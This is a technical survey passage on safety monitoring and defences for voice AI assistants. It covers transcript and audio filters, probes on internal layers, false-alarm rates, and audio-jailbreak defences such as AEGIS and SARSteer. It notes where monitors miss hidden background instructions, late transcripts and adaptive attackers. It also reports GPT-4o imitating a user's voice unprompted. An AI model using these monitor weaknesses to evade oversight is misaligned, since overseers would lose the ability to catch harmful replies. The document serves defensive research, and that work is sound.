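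The transcript may also differ from the assistant's interpretation of the audio. In OpenAI's Realtime API, the voice model processes the audio directly, while a separate recogniser writes the transcript. OpenAI's developer guide, *Building Voice Agents*, describes the transcript as only a rough guide to what the user said. One developer's forum post, *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest*, reports phrases that are in the audio but missing from the transcript, and the reverse. A filter that reads the transcript could therefore approve a sentence that the voice model interpreted differently.

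The transcript can also arrive too late, after the assistant has started to reply. Developers can prevent this by switching off automatic replies, so that the assistant waits until their code has checked the caller's words, but this delays replies to harmless callers too. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), that model took 320 milliseconds on average to respond to audio, so a half-second check would more than double the pause.

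### The encoder and the connector

An audio monitor can detect a child's voice or a scream that doesn't appear in the transcript. If the developer has access to the assistant's own encoder, a probe there requires little extra computation because the encoder already produces the hidden states. Otherwise, the developer can run a separate detector on the same recording.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) takes the second route. Its SoundGuard component scores the waveform for children's voices, celebrities' voices and dangerous sounds. Another component transcribes the speech and applies a text filter. A final step combines the scores according to the service's rules. Combining them matters for risks that neither score reveals alone, such as sexual content in a child's voice. Kang and colleagues report accuracy about 15 percent higher than Gemini 3 used as a judge, at nearly half the latency.

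The test set contains more than 10,000 recordings in 17 languages, but it includes only unsafe recordings that standard transcript filters had failed to flag. The results therefore show that audio detectors help where transcripts fail, but not how often transcripts fail in ordinary calls. The guard and the test are also built around the same list of risks, which probably gives the guard an advantage over a general model.

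A separate detector may react to sounds that the assistant's encoder discards, or miss sounds that it keeps. Probing the connector's output avoids this mismatch, because in an assistant with the usual encoder and connector, a background sound can influence the reply only if information about it passes through the connector. In principle, that makes the connector a sensible place to look for instructions hidden in background sound, though researchers would still have to show that a probe can find them there.

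### Inside the language model

A monitor can detect tone better in the language model's early layers and the request better in its middle layers. The middle layers can also draw on the developer's instructions and earlier turns, so a monitor there may be able to work out what a follow-up request refers to. But the request isn't complete until its last word, and the assistant may start speaking at nearly the same moment.

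Late layers are more useful for monitoring the reply. *Kelp* (2025) describes a monitor that tracks a model's hidden states while the model writes, so that it can stop a harmful answer partway through. It also describes an earlier monitor that applies a linear probe to the last layer at every token. Both need access to the model's internals and were designed for written output. A monitor that reads only these layers can't check how the synthesised voice will sound.

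### The text of the reply

Text filters can check the assistant's words as well as the caller's. With OpenAI's toolkit for voice agents, a developer's filter checks the transcript of the reply every 100 characters by default, and again at the end. This often stops an unsafe reply before the user hears it, because the model generates the transcript faster than the audio plays. But the transcript has to be well ahead of the audio, because the 100 characters between checks are about 17 English words, or almost seven seconds of speech at 150 words a minute.

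A monitor checking an unfinished reply also can't see how it will end. "Disconnecting the gas pipe yourself" could begin an instruction or a warning. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two kinds of error in streaming filters to this missing context. The filters block harmless answers on sensitive topics, and they let through some harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

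*SentGuard* (2026) waits for each sentence to finish, checks it while the model writes the next one, and releases only sentences that pass. Checking before a sentence is complete may work almost as well. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a filter that judges complete text with one that judges every token as it appears, and finds the token-by-token filter only modestly worse. These results come from written chat, where a short wait is less awkward than on a phone call.

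### The sound of the reply

Some failures don't appear in the reply's text. While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. A transcript of that recording might show odd wording, but it wouldn't show the change of voice.

OpenAI responded with a classifier that compares the outgoing voice with the approved one while the model speaks, and blocks the output if they differ. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was 96 percent in English and 95 percent in other languages.

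Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) also warns that the translator may change voice after a long pause, or keep using one voice when several people talk in quick succession. A listener could then attribute a correctly translated sentence to the wrong person.

The tone of a reply can also contradict its words, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" in a mocking voice. To catch this, a monitor would have to compare the sentiment of the text with the tone of the audio. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o and GPT-Live don't describe such a check. Emotional support calls would be a good place to test one first, because a mismatch could do the most harm there.

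### Which point suits which risk?

| Risk | Best place to start | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request in plain words | Transcript | Middle layers, if the request depends on earlier turns |
| Distress or a child's voice | Incoming audio or encoder | Transcript, to establish what the caller wants |
| Instructions hidden in background sound | Connector or middle layers | A check on any action the assistant tries to take |
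| An unauthorised voice | Reply audio | A list of approved voices to compare with |
| A reply whose tone contradicts its words | Reply audio and reply text together | The caller's situation, since a cheerful tone is sometimes fine |

Detecting a cue helps only if it leads to the right action. In Mangla's disconnection call, all four leading systems could identify the beeping monitor when asked, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the hold that utility rules require. Across the whole test, which is scored from 0 to 1, Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these systems' average score by 0.04 and perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28.

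The systems did better when the scenario stated the rule. On emotional calls with a stated rule, the four leading systems gained 0.33 from the audio over a words-only baseline, but they gained nothing measurable when no rule was stated. So a monitor that reports "child's voice, 92 percent" should come with an instruction about what to do next.

Describing the voice in words may also help. On emotional calls whose rule was unstated, a text-only model that received a description of the caller's delivery chose the right action 76 percent of the time. No audio system exceeded 57 percent without help. Mangla wrote the descriptions from the specification of each recording, so they were better than a real detector's would be. Still, the result suggests a simple design in which an audio detector adds a line such as "the caller is whispering and sounds frightened" to the transcript before a text monitor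 reads it.

Quiet distress needs separate testing. When the leading systems recognised a quieter state, such as confusion or resignation, they responded to the words alone in 52 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent when they recognised acute alarm, such as panic or gasping. Most of the recordings were synthetic, and an AI judge approved 247 of the 309 scored recordings for inclusion without a human rating. The judge's ratings matched human ratings on only a third of the 61 clips used to compare them, so some intended cues may be hard to hear.

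### Monitoring an assistant that listens while it speaks

A full-duplex assistant can start answering before the caller finishes, so its monitor has to work with partial sentences. "Turn off the heating" may become "turn off the heating alarm". Even single words can be provisional, like the half-formed words Sternberg and colleagues decoded inside a speech model.

A monitor could match its response to the certainty of the evidence. Uberti and Malkani describe provisional and final records for GPT-Live. A monitor could start a closer check based on the provisional record, but wait for the final record before recommending an account suspension.

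A monitor has more time to check actions than speech. GPT-Live runs tool calls and delegated work on a separate path, so a slow step delays its own result without interrupting the conversation. A monitor could take two seconds to check a request to unlock the front door while the assistant keeps talking. OpenAI's toolkit for voice agents already lets developers hold a tool call until a person approves it.

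Monitors inside a full-duplex model face an additional difficulty, because what they can read depends on the layer and on who is speaking. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the model PersonaPlex. The middle layers favoured the user's upcoming words while the user spoke, and the model's own output while the model spoke. The final layers followed the model's output throughout, even when that output was silence.

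When a user interrupted, the middle layers took about 0.6 seconds to switch back to the user's speech, which is long enough to miss the word "don't". Chang and colleagues tested this with interruptions whose first word is crucial, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex answered 28 percent of them correctly. Adding a vector that pushes the hidden states towards listening at the start of the interruption raised the figure to 45 percent. A probe on those layers might miss the same opening words. A separate speech recogniser wouldn't have this fault, so it is worth keeping one running even when the monitor has access to the model's internals.

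### Is the text beside the audio a faithful record?

Many full-duplex models produce text as well as sound, a design that goes back to Moshi in 2024. Chang and colleagues explain that recent models generate text first and use it to guide the speech. At each time step $t$, the model draws its text $w_t$ and its audio $a_t$ from

$$(w_t, a_t) \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x_t, w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the user's audio and $c_t$ is the conversation so far. A text filter can read each $w_t$ as it appears, without running a recogniser on the reply.

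But the text may appear only slightly before the matching audio. A step in PersonaPlex lasts roughly 80 milliseconds, and a model that generates text at the pace of its speech can't be several sentences ahead. In that case, holding back a 15-word sentence until it is complete would cause about six seconds of silence.

The text also may not match the audio. The text guides the speech, which makes large differences less likely, but the model could still skip a word, pronounce it unclearly or add a sound that has no text. If the caller interrupts, the text can contain words the assistant never spoke. In OpenAI's toolkit for voice agents, an interrupted reply has no final transcript, so the record has a gap where the caller may have been objecting to something. GPT-Live-1 supplies both a transcript of the caller and the text of its reply, but OpenAI's launch announcement gives no figure for how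 closely either matches the audio.

A developer can measure the match by running an independent recogniser on the reply audio and comparing the result with the model's text:

$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the recogniser's version replaces, omits or adds, and $N$ is the number of words in the model's text. If the text has 200 words and the recogniser's version differs in 6, the mismatch is 3 percent. Some of the mismatch comes from the recogniser's mistakes, so the developer needs a baseline from recordings with known wording. A call with a mismatch far above the baseline deserves a closer check, as does any single difference that reverses the meaning, such as a missing "not".

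### What companies have deployed

In 2024, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-4o relied heavily on text. OpenAI transcribed both sides of the conversation, ran its existing moderation model on the transcripts, and blocked the output in serious cases. The voice classifier was an exception. OpenAI also built filters to block music. It reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe.

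GPT-Live's safeguards can respond in more ways. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation and can redirect the model, interrupt with a spoken safety message or end the call. Automated monitors may cut off conversations about biological or chemical harm, and can degrade the service for users who repeatedly abuse it. OpenAI also restricts ChatGPT's version to predefined voices and may notify linked parents when a teenager shows signs of suicidal intent. The system card doesn't specify which checks use transcripts and which use audio.

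The card also doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates for these monitors. Its scores measure the safety of the model's replies. On difficult prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for the older voice model. On emotional reliance it scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the older model, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI built this test around cases that the older models had handled badly, which favours the new one. Testers also tried child-coded voices, but they switched off the system-level safeguards, so those results can't show how well the monitors work either.

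Outside developers who use OpenAI's Realtime API get some protection by default. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that classifiers monitor sessions and can halt conversations that break the rules on harmful content. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also watermarked supported GPT-Live audio with SynthID. The watermark helps people identify synthetic speech afterwards, for example in a fraud investigation, but it can't stop a harmful reply.

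Google has published less about voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists general content policies, such as those on hate speech and dangerous instructions, but describes no safeguard specific to speech. It refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which Flash Live is based, for risks and mitigations. Google may well run voice checks that it doesn't describe in the Flash Live card.

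Security companies are starting to inspect recordings too. *Zscaler extends AI Guard to inspect audio before tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that transcribes meetings and customer calls before an AI tool receives them, then applies the rules it uses for text. The delay from transcription matters less for an uploaded file than for a live call. The product should catch clearly spoken instructions, but it will miss anything its recogniser leaves out of the transcript.

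### False alarms in a million calls

Harmful calls are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Take one million calls, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor that detects 95 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones:

| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

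Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of harmful calls, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If the assistant hung up at every alert, it would end 9,999 harmless calls to stop 95 harmful ones. It makes more sense for each alert to trigger a slower, more careful check. Suppose that check confirms 90 percent of the harmful calls it receives and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the harmless ones. About 86 harmful calls and 200 harmless ones would still be flagged, so 30 percent of the final alerts would be correct. However, the system would now miss 14 or 15 harmful calls instead of 5.

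The developer can recover some of these by making the fast monitor more sensitive. If it flags 99 percent of harmful calls and 5 percent of harmless ones, the careful check receives about 50,000 calls and flags 89 harmful ones, along with 1,000 harmless ones by mistake. That many false alerts may be acceptable if each leads only to the offer of a helpline number, but not if each leads to a call to the police.

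The 2 percent figure also depends on the careful check making different mistakes from the fast monitor. If both read the same faulty transcript, the careful check might wrongly confirm 30 percent of the harmless calls. That would leave about 3,000 false alarms, and fewer than 3 percent of the final alerts would be correct. A check that goes back to the audio is more likely to catch a transcription error.

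By the same arithmetic, precision in a published test carries over to live calls only if the problem is equally common in both. Suppose half the samples in a test had the wrong voice, and a classifier caught all of them with 96 percent precision. Its false-alarm rate would be about 4 percent. If only 1 in 10,000 live calls had the wrong voice, roughly 1 alert in 400 would be correct.

Streaming makes false alarms harder to control, because a monitor may check each call many times. If a monitor makes 30 checks in a call, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it flags

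$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$$

of harmless calls, or about 260,000 in a million. Successive checks usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a developer who wants a 1 percent rate per call should measure it per call. With independent checks, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,000.

A monitor can also have a high overall detection rate and still miss every case of one serious risk. Suppose 95 of the 100 harmful calls contain a dangerous request in plain words, and the other 5 come from children in danger whose words sound harmless. A transcript monitor that caught the first 95 and missed the other 5 would still have a detection rate of 95 percent. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes that developers and clinicians agree in advance on critical failures that block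 deployment, however good the average is. Hussein describes this proposal as untested. A voice assistant's developer could apply the same idea by setting a separate minimum detection rate for each risk.

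## Does reading or changing internal layers make audio models safer?

Several research groups have gone beyond monitoring and altered the model itself to stop harmful replies. Some of these defences work very well on published attacks, but it is less clear whether they respond to harmful requests or to unusual recordings.

### AEGIS and the risk-to-refusal gap

A jailbreak could succeed because the model does not detect that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) investigated which happens in six audio-language models. They collected harmful recordings that a model had answered unsafely and harmless ones that it had answered normally. At every layer of the language model, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last input position. They also applied the logit lens to the reply and summed the probabilities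 of tokens that usually open a refusal.

In Qwen2-Audio, the probe separated the two groups increasingly well through the middle and late layers, while the refusal probability stayed near zero throughout. The other five models showed a similar pattern. Liao and colleagues call this the risk-to-refusal gap and conclude that the failure occurs after the model has detected the risk.

The refusal probability in the top layers, which is one side of the gap, was bound to be low because they kept only recordings of harmful requests that the model had answered. The probe's success is the real finding, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. If erasing the probe's direction made the model stop refusing plain harmful requests, that would be evidence that refusal depends on that direction.

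AEGIS, the defence they built on this finding, leaves the original weights alone and adds two parts. One is a gate, a small neural network attached to a middle layer $\ell_g$ that the researchers choose for each model using the probes. The other is a set of LoRA adapters in the later layers:

$$g = \sigma\big(f_\theta(h_{\ell_g})\big), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, B_\ell(A_\ell(h_\ell)).$$

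The gate $f_\theta$ turns the hidden state at the last prompt position into a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the small trained matrices $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ push each later layer towards a refusal, more strongly when the score is higher. The system then raises $\alpha$ step by step until the reply meets a set criterion for refusal.

The researchers train both parts together with the loss

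$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathrm{BCE}(g, z) + 0.01\,g,$$

where $z$ is 1 for harmful recordings and 0 for harmless ones. The first term penalises departures from the desired reply, the second penalises wrong risk scores, and the third discourages the gate from opening without need.

Because the push grows until the model refuses, the gate largely determines whether the model refuses. A developer might get most of the same protection by having the gate trigger a fixed refusal message, without changing the later layers. Liao and colleagues don't test this simpler design, so their results are better evidence for reading the middle layers than for changing the late ones.

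### How well AEGIS works, and what it costs

The tests used the jailbreak collections AJailBench, JALMBench and SACRED-Bench, which together include altered waveforms, disguised requests, requests in other languages, and harmful requests inside conversations between several speakers. A text safety model, Llama Guard 3, judged the replies. Averaged over models and collections, the share of unsafe replies fell from 17.9 percent to 0.4 percent when training included examples from the collection under test, and to 2.6 percent when it did not.

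The researchers measured needless refusals with a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. The table gives the results for four of the six models, as percentages before and after adding AEGIS. In each case, the collection being tested was left out of training.

| Model | Unsafe, AJailBench | Unsafe, JALMBench | Unsafe, SACRED-Bench | Needless refusals |
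|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.9 → 0.1 | 16.9 → 7.5 | 17.2 → 0.0 | 10.8 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 12.6 → 0.8 | 16.7 → 0.8 | 42.5 → 0.0 | 36.8 → 42.1 |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 7.2 → 4.0 | 4.4 → 2.4 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 26.8 → 28.1 |
| Voxtral Small | 18.9 → 10.3 | 22.8 → 13.2 | 26.4 → 0.4 | 3.2 → 12.8 |

Results vary widely around the average of 2.6 percent. For Voxtral Small and Ultravox, more than half of the unsafe replies remained on two of the three collections. Qwen2-Audio, which Liao and colleagues use for their detailed comparisons, is among the models with the best results.

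They describe the increase in needless refusals as marginal. With training on the tested collection, the average rate across the six models rose by 6.3 percentage points, from about 17 to 23 percent. When that collection was left out of training, Voxtral Small refused four times as many harmless questions as before. People asking a voice assistant innocent questions about medicines or knives would notice such an increase.

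The gate keeps needless refusals from rising much more. Qwen2-Audio's rate of needless refusals rose by 5.3 points with the gate, and by 21.9 points when the researchers removed it so that the late adapters acted on every recording. Protection was about the same, with at most 0.8 percent of replies unsafe with the gate and at most 2.2 percent without it. Liao and colleagues report no scores on ordinary audio tasks, so the effect on normal use beyond refusals is unknown.

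### What the gate may be detecting

The harmful training recordings came from the jailbreak collections, while the harmless ones were ordinary written prompts that the researchers converted to speech. A gate could therefore do well on this material by learning to recognize clean recordings of one synthetic voice and treating everything else as dangerous.

The AEGIS gate may open for anything unfamiliar. The XSTest results don't rule this out, because those questions are also plain prompts in a synthetic voice. Success on collections left out of training doesn't rule it out either, since recordings in all three may differ from the harmless ones in the same general way. In Qwen2-Audio, AEGIS did slightly better on SACRED-Bench when training left it out (0.0 percent unsafe, against 1.6 percent when training included it). That difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the gate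 opens for anything unfamiliar.

A better test would include harmless conversations between several speakers, as well as harmless requests in the same languages and with the same kinds of distortion as the harmful ones. A gate that stayed closed for these would have to be responding to the request itself.

Text safeguards already have this kind of problem. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that current safeguards often rely on keywords that happen to go with the training labels, and do much worse when the keywords change. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues cite a classifier for bioweapons prompts that let some harmful ones through because it had learned to treat academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness.

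Liao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested AEGIS against an attacker who knows about the gate and tries to keep its score low. All six models have public weights, so an attacker could study a gate attached to one of them.

### Other defences on the same model

Liao and colleagues also ran several earlier defences on Qwen2-Audio, retraining them on their own data where necessary. The first three columns give the percentage of unsafe replies.

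| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Needless refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| RRS | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | +11.3 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| Whisper transcription first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| AEGIS, tested collection left out | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

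A defence that reduces unsafe replies to one kind of attack can increase them for another. Transcribing the audio with Whisper first nearly eliminated unsafe replies to the multi-speaker conversations, with almost no increase in needless refusals, but almost doubled unsafe replies on JALMBench. RRS, a training method from *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* by Yang, Qu and colleagues, also increased unsafe replies on JALMBench.

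**SARSteer** changes hidden states without any training. It takes 100 harmful spoken requests, adds the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the written part of the prompt, and averages the change this causes in the hidden states. That average is the refusal vector $v$. Adding $v$ to every request would also make the model refuse harmless ones, so the method first removes the part of $v$ that lies along the ten main directions in which harmless requests vary:

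$$h' = h + \alpha\,(I - UU^\top)\,v.$$

The columns of $U$ are those ten directions. In *SARSteer*'s tests, Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful replies to one set of spoken requests fell from 51.6 to 10.8 percent. The balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, rose from 70.2 to 80.0 percent.

That is hard to reconcile with an increase of 41.6 points in needless refusals. One possible reason is that the two papers used different harmless training data. *SARSteer* pairs each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words, such as obtaining an official bank statement instead of faking one. Liao and colleagues used more general harmless prompts, which may have left $U$ without the directions that protect borderline questions. The papers also judged replies differently. *SARSteer* reports 48.8 percent harmful replies from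 the undefended model on AJailBench, whereas Liao and colleagues report 12.6 percent on a subset of it, so their absolute figures aren't comparable.

*SARSteer* uses text for steering because vectors from speech increased harmful replies. On the same set of requests, one speech vector raised the rate from 51.6 percent to 84.0 percent, and another raised it to 90.8 percent. The paper argues that harmful and harmless speech lie too far apart at every layer for such steering to work.

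The first of those failures has a simpler explanation. The vector pointed from harmful requests towards harmless ones, so adding it may just have made the model treat harmful requests as harmless. This fits Foo and Lee's experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni, where removing the difference between harmful and harmless requests made the model less likely to refuse. The second vector pointed in the right direction, from answered requests towards refused ones, and its failure remains unexplained. Foo and Lee's speech direction did influence refusal, so the broader claim that speech hidden states can't support safety steering seems too strong.

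**ALMGuard** changes the sound before the encoder processes it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) accordingly classes it as an external guardrail. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, add one small, fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every recording. They place it in the frequency bands with the highest score

$$s_f = \frac{g_f^{\text{safe}}}{g_f^{\text{asr}} + \varepsilon},$$

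where $g_f^{\text{safe}}$ is how strongly band $f$ affects the model's tendency to give a safe reply and $g_f^{\text{asr}}$ is how strongly it affects transcription. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

On Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 52.5 to 16.1 percent. It works mainly against attacks that alter the sound. It cut the success rate of one such attack from 86.4 to 3.1 percent, though random noise cut it almost as far, to 3.7 percent. Persuasive wording still succeeded 46.2 percent of the time, down from 47.6 percent. This may be why ALMGuard gave no protection in Liao and colleagues' comparison, where much of the material relies on wording or on how a conversation is structured.

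Jin and colleagues report that ALMGuard also withstands attackers who adapt to it. They support its generality with a bound on $R$, the expected safety loss on new attacks, given the average loss $\hat{R}$ on $n$ training attacks:

$$R(\delta) \le \hat{R}(\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

This bound holds with probability $1-\alpha$ if the pattern $\delta$ is fixed in advance and new attacks come from the same distribution as the training attacks. But the researchers fitted $\delta$ to the training attacks, and real attackers look for new kinds of attack, so the bound offers little reassurance in practice.

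**SPIRIT** (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AEGIS, because it modifies activations while the model runs. The paper studies attacks that add noise too faint to notice, some of which succeeded every time. Its patches raised robustness to as much as 99 percent, with no retraining and a negligible loss of usefulness. These attacks alter the sound, and Liao and colleagues didn't include SPIRIT in their comparison, so its effect on disguised wording or multi-speaker conversations is unknown.

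### A safety probe trained on synthetic speech

Two unrelated systems share the name OmniGuard. One is the separate safety model that works across text, images, video and audio. *OmniGuard* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, a small classifier that reads the hidden states of the model it protects and only raises an alert.

To choose a layer, the researchers compared recordings with their transcripts. Let $a_i$ be the average hidden state for recording $i$ and $t_j$ the one for transcript $j$. They looked for the layer that maximises

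$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(a_i, t_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos(a_i, t_j).$$

The score is high when a recording resembles its own transcript more than it resembles other transcripts. In LLaMA-Omni, it peaked at layer 21 of 32. The researchers then converted written safety examples to speech and trained the classifier on that layer's hidden states.

The classifier caught 98.9 percent of spoken requests from AdvBench and 96.0 percent from HarmBench. These sets contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 percent. On a set that also includes harmless comments, accuracy was 82.0 percent, while a text version of OmniGuard scored 93.2 percent on the same material in writing. The text version reads a much larger model, which may account for some of this difference, but the harmful-only sets show no general drop in accuracy from text to speech.

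Verma and colleagues also didn't test whether a probe trained on text works on speech. They picked a layer where text and speech have similar representations, but then trained the probe on speech. They showed that the chosen layer beats three others by 5 to 14 points for text, but made no such comparison for audio, so the benefit of choosing a layer this way is untested for audio.

### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

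Researchers have also steered hidden states to fix faults unrelated to refusal. Whisper often transcribes pure noise as fluent sentences, so a safety filter on its transcript would check words that nobody said. In *AudioSAE*, steering with a sparse autoencoder cut false speech detections in a small Whisper model by 70 percent. A plain steering vector helped less. On one collection of background noise, it lowered the false detection rate from 51 to 32 percent, while the autoencoder lowered it to 14 percent.

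These percentages come from Whisper's own estimate of the probability that a recording contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues also used that estimate to choose which features to adjust. The experiment shows that they could change the estimate, which is only indirect evidence that Whisper stopped inventing sentences.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, which includes Whisper large-v3, a far bigger model. They counted how many of 26,963 non-speech recordings pass Whisper's built-in non-speech filter and measured the damage to real transcription.

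| Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech accepted as speech | Word errors, difficult English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.9% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Plain steering, last layer | 82.4% | 6.7% | 14.2% |
| Autoencoder steering, last layer | 29.0% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| Autoencoder steering, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 7.6% | 66.2% |

Before any steering, linear classifiers could predict which recordings would get past the filter almost equally well from the raw hidden states and from the autoencoder's features. Given one recording that got past and one that didn't, the classifiers ranked the first higher 77 percent of the time with the raw states and 80 percent with the features, averaged across layers. But steering the raw states achieved very little, while steering the features removed most of the errors. How well a classifier can read a property from a representation is therefore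 a poor guide to how well steering that representation can control the property.

The Chinese results suggest that a safety fix tested mainly in English may work poorly in other languages. The researchers think the autoencoder distorts Chinese speech because its training data probably contained none. Passing hidden states through it increased the errors even without steering.

In the small Whisper, the same steering at layer 1 reduced false detections to 0.9 percent, the best score in the study, but it also left the model unable to transcribe, with a word error rate above 100 percent on clear English. The researchers had tuned the steering strength for the last layer, so this result is weak evidence about layer 1 in general. It does show that a broken model can look safe on a measure that only counts unwanted outputs.

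Retraining can still beat steering. Calm-Whisper, an earlier method that retrains a few attention heads in the decoder, had a false detection rate of 15.5 percent on one collection of city sounds and hardly affected English transcription. The best steering had a rate of 19.9 percent and nearly doubled transcription errors on difficult English speech.

### Steering a model to listen

Chang and colleagues' vector for helping full-duplex models catch the start of an interruption is a different case, because they add it only for a moment. To get the vector, they subtract the model's average hidden state while speaking from its average while listening. They then add this difference when an interruption begins:

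$$\tilde{h}^{(t)} = h^{(t)} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t - t_0}{3}\right)\mu, \qquad t_0 \le t < t_0 + 3.$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference and $t_0$ is the moment the interruption starts. The push fades out over three time steps, about a quarter of a second in PersonaPlex.

| Model | First word picked up: no interruption / interruption / steered | Correct answers: no interruption / interruption / steered |
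|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 74% / 40% / 72% | 49% / 28% / 45% |
| Moshi | 67% / 29% / 64% | 43% / 22% / 34% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 29% / 16% / 24% | 10% / 3% / 17% |

Steering almost restored the first word in PersonaPlex and Moshi. Moshi's answers recovered less, so picking up the word wasn't always enough for a correct answer. Raon-SpeechChat answered more questions correctly with steering than without any interruption, which suggests that the steering vector does something besides undoing the delay, or that the test is noisy. Chang and colleagues ran a general test of full-duplex conversation and found no loss.

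The push probably has small side effects because it is brief and well timed, much as the gate explains AEGIS's small side effects. Like AEGIS, the method also depends on the accuracy of the detector that triggers it. Chang and colleagues use a simple loudness detector and say that noisy rooms or several speakers may require a better one. They didn't test the method's effect on safety.

### Probes in production text assistants

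Companies already use probes to monitor written conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The researchers trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with the same model prompted to act as a judge. The table gives the error rates for both methods.

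| Error | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a harmless coding prompt | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short attack request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses one inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses one that builds up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
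| Misses one using a known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses one that an AI model has disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The improved probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge. The researchers got the best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8 percent to Gemini.

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all positions, which dilutes a short harmful passage:

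$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

The improved probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This matters even more for speech, because a short request can be a tiny part of a call. At Voxtral's 12.5 vectors a second, a ten-minute call produces 7,500 vectors, and a three-second request occupies about 38 of them, or half a percent. But taking the maximum also raises the risk of false alarms, because every extra position is another chance for one. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

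Anthropic also combines a probe with a separate classifier. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is linear and reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, so there is no need to pick one. Its score determines which conversations go to a second stage, where the system averages the scores of the probe and a small language model. Their errors are more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so each can catch some of what the other misses. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

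Developers often have to train probes on synthetic examples to protect privacy. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes for the Japanese company Rakuten to find personal data in text, without access to real customer messages. It ran them on a small model alongside the main one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes trained on synthetic text generalised well to varied real text. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for audio, because synthetic speech differs from real speech in sound as well as wording.

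### Before trusting a probe on speech

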